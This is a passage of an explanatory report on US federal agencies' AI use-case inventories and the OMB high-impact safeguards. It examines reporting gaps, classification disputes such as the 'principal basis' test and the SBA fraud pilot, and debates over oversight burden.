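NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 new entries, more than a quarter of the increase. Its count rose from 18 use cases to 425. Excluding NASA, the total grew by about 51 percent. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and use of AI had not changed much, and that it was now listing research and development uses it had previously left out. NASA had among the most entries of any agency in GAO's audit for 2022, so its low figure for 2024 was probably the anomaly.

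The Department of Energy added another 261 entries, an increase of 330 percent, though the reason is less clear. Its inventory had also grown in 2023, which it attributed to clearer rules on research, and then shrank the following year. Excluding NASA and Energy, the total still grew by about 40 percent.

### New use or better reporting?

Some of the remaining growth is probably real. Brookings found that 26 agencies listed more uses than in 2024 and that nine reported uses for the first time. It attributed the overall rise partly to clearer instructions and partly to wider use of AI, but could not say how much each contributed.

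Officials have sometimes treated the number of reported uses as a measure of how much agencies use AI. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then Federal Chief Information Officer, wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use" in a year. The number of inventory entries had more than doubled, but the inventories did not measure how heavily agencies used each system.

The best evidence on how complete the inventories are comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), where the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the date each use began with the date it entered the inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the agency's internal list grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. The IRS had started 84 of the 126 since June 2022, so most of the growth was new activity. But 43 uses that began before August 2022 did not appear on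 the list until 2023 or later. One tool for detecting possible insider threats took more than two and a half years to appear.

The rules also changed during that time. In 2023, agencies had to include every regression model, a common statistical technique, but in 2024 they did not. An agency's total could therefore fall even if it had not stopped using any of its systems.

The government-wide total also doesn't show how many systems are in operation. About 9 percent of the 2025 entries were for retired systems. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the entries that listed a stage were pilots or had not reached deployment.

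### What counts as one use

Agencies also differ in how they divide their AI into entries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI in the Federal Government*, an analysis of the 2024 inventory, argues that the total was probably inflated because agencies often listed systems rather than uses. The Department of Energy, for example, listed one AI-assisted word processor three times. By the think tank's count, the Justice Department's 240 entries covered only about 100 to 110 distinct uses, and 12 of them were licence plate readers.

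GAO found the opposite problem at the IRS, where one entry covered more than one use of a tool. The agency had built the tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units now used it to pick returns for enforcement. GAO thought these uses should have separate entries because their risks differ and each might need its own decision about whether it is high-impact. IRS officials replied that the uses had a similar goal and so formed one use case.

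GAO's approach is closer to OMB's definition, which is based on the specific scenario in which an agency uses AI. Under that approach, some of the Justice Department's plate readers could reasonably have separate entries, since each bureau might use them for different investigations. The three entries for one word processor are harder to defend. Choices like these can considerably raise or lower an agency's total, so totals from different agencies are comparable only if the agencies make these choices in the same way.

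Tracking a use from one year to the next is also difficult. Each entry should have a permanent identifier, but not every agency maintains these, and OMB's 2025 guidance lets agencies delete them from the public version. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Many of the unmatched 2024 uses may have ended, but others may have new names.

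A use can also disappear from an inventory without explanation. The Justice Department's 2023 inventory listed the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image analysis service that can recognize faces, but its 2024 inventory did not. The omission alone does not show that the FBI had stopped using Rekognition.

### What the inventories leave out

Many of the AI uses missing from the public inventories are lawfully withheld. Of the 126 uses on the IRS's internal list in June 2025, 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. In December 2024, the IRS had published 49 of its 107 uses, leaving out 58, more than the 54 listed in the entire Treasury Department's public inventory.

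GAO found problems in 62 entries on the internal list, and more than a quarter of the active uses had no stated benefit. The list omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometric identification. IRS officials said they had not known the contractor was using AI. The agency's criminal investigators had left out several tools for gathering online information, partly because they found the 2024 rules on commercial products unclear. They told GAO they planned to submit seven more uses.

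Contracts are a likely source of further omissions. About 80 percent of the IRS's listed uses involved contractors, but as of May 2025 its procurement office had not reviewed existing contracts for AI. The team that maintained the inventory also lost more than three-quarters of its staff in 2025, suspended its quality reviews and began accepting partial entries. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it issued a policy that clarified the rules for contractors and sensitive uses.

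The Small Business Administration took much longer to publish an inventory. Its first, with seven uses, appeared on 12 March 2026, six weeks after the deadline. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the agency had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but officials, who had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer, believed there was nothing to report for 2021 to 2023. In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and promised on its website to publish an inventory by December. It did not do so, and officials could not tell GAO why, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decision.

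The new inventory was incomplete too. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general found that it omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, FedScoop reported. FedScoop connected the pilot with a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with the data analysis company Palantir in January. The agency signed it after the deadline for sending entries to OMB but two months before publishing the inventory. OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year but generally does not require it. The inspector general recommended a process for collecting information on all the agency's AI uses, and the agency agreed.

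Across the government, the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), according to Brookings. The Trump administration launched DOGE in early 2025 to cut waste and fraud, partly by using modern technology. OMB's 2025 guidance does not exempt DOGE by name, and it requires agencies to list AI that third parties develop for them. An agency that used DOGE's AI for its own work was therefore apparently required to report it, unless another exclusion applied. It is unclear how many such systems there were.

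### The 2026 inventory

OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory as of early December 2026. Agencies may already have them, since the 2025 instructions also circulated privately. Agencies must still report every year. Entries were due on 16 December in 2024 and 22 December in 2025, so a similar deadline this year would leave little time for any agency still waiting for instructions.

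## Do the principles change how agencies use AI?

The nine principles alone have had little visible effect on particular AI systems. OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI, which turn several of the principles into working rules, have had more. Around the compliance deadline of 3 April 2026, some agencies documented their safeguards, and a few retired systems or moved them back to an earlier stage. Others decided that a system was not high-impact after all, so the safeguards no longer applied to it.

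### The duty to fix or retire AI

The order requires agencies to fix or retire AI that conflicts with its principles, but no agency appears to have publicly said it retired a system for that reason.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury at least published the plan that the order required, its *Executive Order 13960 Consistency Plan* (2022). AI leads in the department's bureaus assessed 14 of their own use cases, 11 from the IRS and three from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints banknotes. The department concluded that none of the 14 could affect civil rights or civil liberties. It did not explain this conclusion, which is surprising because the IRS used many of its tools for tax compliance and fraud detection.

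The Treasury promised to "strive" to carry out, within 180 days, its plans for the use cases "requiring mitigation", but it did not identify those use cases or describe what was wrong with them. The next steps it listed were administrative, such as adding people to oversee AI and drafting compliance principles. It did not mention retiring any use cases.

M-25-21 set a similar requirement with a firmer deadline. Agencies had to stop using high-impact AI that lacked the minimum practices, and more evidence shows that they acted on this requirement. FedScoop reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. NASA said it had removed such uses from its inventory.

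### Safeguards before and after the deadline

For 2025, agencies labelled 445 of their AI use cases high-impact, about 12 percent of the total. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of them. In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 16.5 percent of that year's total. The share fell partly because NASA called only one of its 425 uses high-impact in 2025. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

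Brookings found that the inventories published in early 2026 lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses. Brookings counted a safeguard as missing if an agency described it as "in process" but was already using the system.

A blank field does not prove that the safeguard is missing. Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published more detail in 2024 about how it protected veterans. Friedler said the department might be taking the same care without describing it, but that the missing detail gave "a lot less confidence" that it was.

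The inventories were due two months before the deadline for the minimum practices, so an agency with an unfinished impact assessment in January was not necessarily breaking the rules. Agencies had less excuse for older systems, because M-24-10 had already required similar safeguards by December 2024.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April deadline. The table shows how six of them had changed their inventories, or what was still missing.

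| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported full compliance |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but had not finished the independent review or monitoring plans |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
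| EPA | Had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use; removed the label from a records system |
| Energy | Removed the label from two deployed uses, both Microsoft Copilot products |

The update from Veterans Affairs alone probably makes Brookings' 85 percent figure out of date. But completed fields are only an agency's own account of its safeguards, and outsiders can't tell from them how well a system was tested. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had neither updated their inventories nor answered FedScoop. The missing updates from Justice and Homeland Security are the most worrying, because both departments use AI in law enforcement.

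Homeland Security posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had generally completed the safeguard fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices, but ICE gave no reason for the change.

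ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One was the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The other screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January. These are the most consequential retirements in the updates, but it is unclear whether the safeguards contributed to them. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended.

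### Why there are so few waivers

Few agencies have reported using a waiver. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, which waived the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department also labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would make the waiver unnecessary.

Waivers may be scarce because agencies find the practices manageable, or because they have easier ways to avoid them. Taking a system out of the high-impact category requires less paperwork than a waiver and does not need the Chief AI Officer's approval. It also exempts the system from all the minimum practices, whereas a waiver covers only the practices listed in it.

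### How much turns on classification

Most AI uses that required extra safeguards still did after the rules changed. Among the uses that Brookings could match across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 175 of those flagged as rights-impacting or safety-impacting were relabeled high-impact, and 32 lost the extra safeguards. Eight uses that had not been flagged also became high-impact, including some in medical diagnosis and billing.

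The 32 cases include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The definition in M-25-21 uses the words "a principal basis", so a decision can have more than one. An agency that reads it as "the" principal basis will exclude more systems than the text does.

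Offices within the same department have applied the test differently. Brookings found that ICE marked uses as not high-impact when the output was not a principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, also part of Homeland Security, labelled uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis" for action. At the Justice Department, one office listed PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, as high-impact, while another listed what seems to be the same tool as not high-impact. Reports have linked PATTERN to decisions about early release.

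Differences between departments are larger. High-impact uses made up 59 percent of the Veterans Affairs inventory, 36 percent at Justice and 23 percent at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. Health and Human Services had two high-impact uses among nearly 450, and neither was in operation yet. The department had flagged four uses in 2024 but labeled none of them high-impact in 2025.

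One of the four is a Palantir system that extracts information from scanned notices about children separated from their parents at the border. The department reasoned that the system only extracts data and so is not a principal basis for any decision. That is plausible if staff check the results against the notices, but less so if they rely on the extracted data to decide which cases to follow up, because a missed detail could delay help for a child.

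Another is a planned tool that would read scholarship essays from future nurses and other health workers and "do the first cut at scoring". The department did not even list it as presumed high-impact. A busy reviewer could easily read an essay less closely because it got a low first score.

Agencies across government put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". They sometimes publish only a very short reason, or none. In its July update, Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity tool for travellers into this category without giving a reason. It also deleted the safeguard information it had published.

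### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

A disagreement at the Small Business Administration (SBA) over its Palantir pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans shows how much depends on the workflow around a system. The agency announced in July 2026 that it would expand the pilot. According to SBA's *News release 26-74* (2026), the software helps staff analyse large datasets, flag anomalies, spot signs of coordinated schemes and speed up investigative leads.

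The agency's inspector general said in September that the pilot falls under OMB's definition of high-impact AI. Managers disagreed, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", the inspector general said, according to FedScoop.

Suppose the software flags a borrower because five loan applications came from the same address. The address might belong to a fraudster, or to a building that rents desks to small firms. If staff suspend the borrower because of the flag, the software's output is clearly a principal basis for a decision that affects access to credit. If an investigator first obtains bank records and finds that the businesses never existed, the managers have a stronger argument that the flag was not a principal basis, because the records would justify the decision without it.

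The agency has suspended more than 150,000 pandemic borrowers, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SBA Analytics Initiative May Accelerate Pandemic-Era Relief Fraud Enforcement* (2026). It is unclear how many of those suspensions, if any, began with a flag from the software.

The inspector general has the stronger position for now. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, and an official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact has to document why. The managers might be right about this pilot, but the inspector general found that the agency had not convened its AI governance board or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses, which would have tested their view.

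If the pilot is high-impact, the agency would normally have to test the software, assess its effects and give borrowers a way to appeal. It might have claimed the exemption for limited pilots at first, but the exemption became harder to justify after the July expansion. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but that does not mean it agreed to relabel the pilot as high-impact.

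### AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management has given agencies much more detailed advice on the "principal basis" test. Its director, Kupor (2026), argues in the memorandum *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that many common uses are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, screening résumés and, under certain conditions, scoring and ranking candidates.

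Under the memorandum, human review takes a tool out of the high-impact category only if the deciding official independently reviews the application and justifies the decision from it, so that the official would reach the same result from the source documents. If officials just approve what the AI produces, agencies must treat the tool as high-impact. Any score must also be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

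These conditions are sensible, but they limit how much time the tool can save, because an official who reads every application in full gains less from an AI summary. Reading only the summary saves hours but makes it a principal basis for the decision. Pressure to hire quickly will push officials towards relying on the summary, and an agency would need to audit their work to notice.

The memorandum is advisory, and M-25-21 takes precedence if the two conflict. But the Office of Personnel Management wrote the memorandum in consultation with OMB and supplied model wording for agencies that want to document a determination or request a waiver. If agencies describe their actual workflow instead of copying the template, this wording should lead to fuller explanations than some have given so far.

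Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clear instructions but told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that a tool can strongly influence an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards. Anex-Ries considered AI that assesses and summarizes individual applicants the most striking example.

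### Who has time to check?

Much of this depends on having enough people to review AI output. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. He would let AI agents run without a person only under strict conditions, including minimal access privileges and continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

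Rojas was speaking at a conference, mainly about IT and security, and was not announcing department policy. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection took the opposite view at the same event. Rojas's remark still points to a weakness in how agencies apply the "principal basis" test. An agency often avoids the high-impact label by saying that an employee makes the decision. If staff cuts leave that employee no time to review the evidence, the AI's output becomes a principal basis for the decision, and the agency should label the system high-impact.

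The offices that oversee AI are often small too. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined public records from 266 agencies up to October 2024. Of the 80 Chief AI Officers it identified, 89 percent had another main job, such as Chief Information Officer. Most agencies had not requested money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested much more, the agencies that made such requests sought an average of about $270,000 to run the officer's office.

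Agencies had become much better at filing the required documents. Among large agencies, 86 percent had submitted a compliance plan under M-24-10 or a statement that they did not use AI, while only 12 percent of the agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the AI plans it required. But few of the compliance plans explained their safeguards for generative AI. Of the 42 agencies that filed a full plan, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, 14 specified safeguards and only nine explained how those safeguards worked.

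### Too much burden or too little protection?

Some officials think the rules, or agencies' fear of them, slow the adoption of useful AI. In the blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, the Office of Personnel Management's chief information officer, argues that agencies too often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. An employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misuse, while other people get the benefits. "Many people freeze", Starr writes, which leaves applicants with a hiring process that takes 87 days on average.

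Starr is right that delay does harm. But most AI in the inventories is not high-impact, so the minimum practices cannot explain slow adoption in general. Brookings interviewed current and former employees at eight agencies and pointed mainly to shortages of skilled staff, cautious managers, rigid budgets and older rules on procurement and security. Some employees said that White House directives had helped them justify experimenting. This suggests that clearer rules could reduce delay as much as looser ones.

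Critics on the other side think agencies have too much freedom to exempt themselves from the requirements. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, argues that M-25-21's pilot exemption, vaguer practices and broader waiver standard will produce uneven protection, especially at agencies with few experts. The objection to waivers is weak because M-24-10 allowed them on the same grounds. The concern about discretion is much better supported, given how differently ICE and Customs and Border Protection classified similar uses.

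Friedler has suggested asking whether AI is "part of the decision-making process", which would be easier to determine than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. That test would cover the fraud pilot and the essay-scoring tool, but also many minor tools, such as a search engine that finds a page in a case file. Agencies would have to use scarce staff time on impact assessments for these minor tools. A narrower remedy would keep the current test but have someone outside the office that runs the system check each decision to remove the label.

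Disclosure can be useful even when nobody enforces the rules. Because agencies publish their classifications, researchers could compare the two Homeland Security offices, and reporters could see which safeguard entries disappeared in July. But publicity does not force an agency to explain itself. Health and Human Services did not answer FedScoop's repeated questions about why it had so few high-impact uses.

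Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, argue that disclosure could build trust, but only with consistent public consultation. They complain that most inventory entries are about a sentence long, which makes it hard to tell responsible uses from dangerous ones. For example, they defend AI translation at the border when no interpreter is available, although a brief description might make it sound inhumane.

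They prefer the approach in France, where a 2016 law requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm helped make an administrative decision about them and to let them appeal to a human. M-25-21 does not require that notice.
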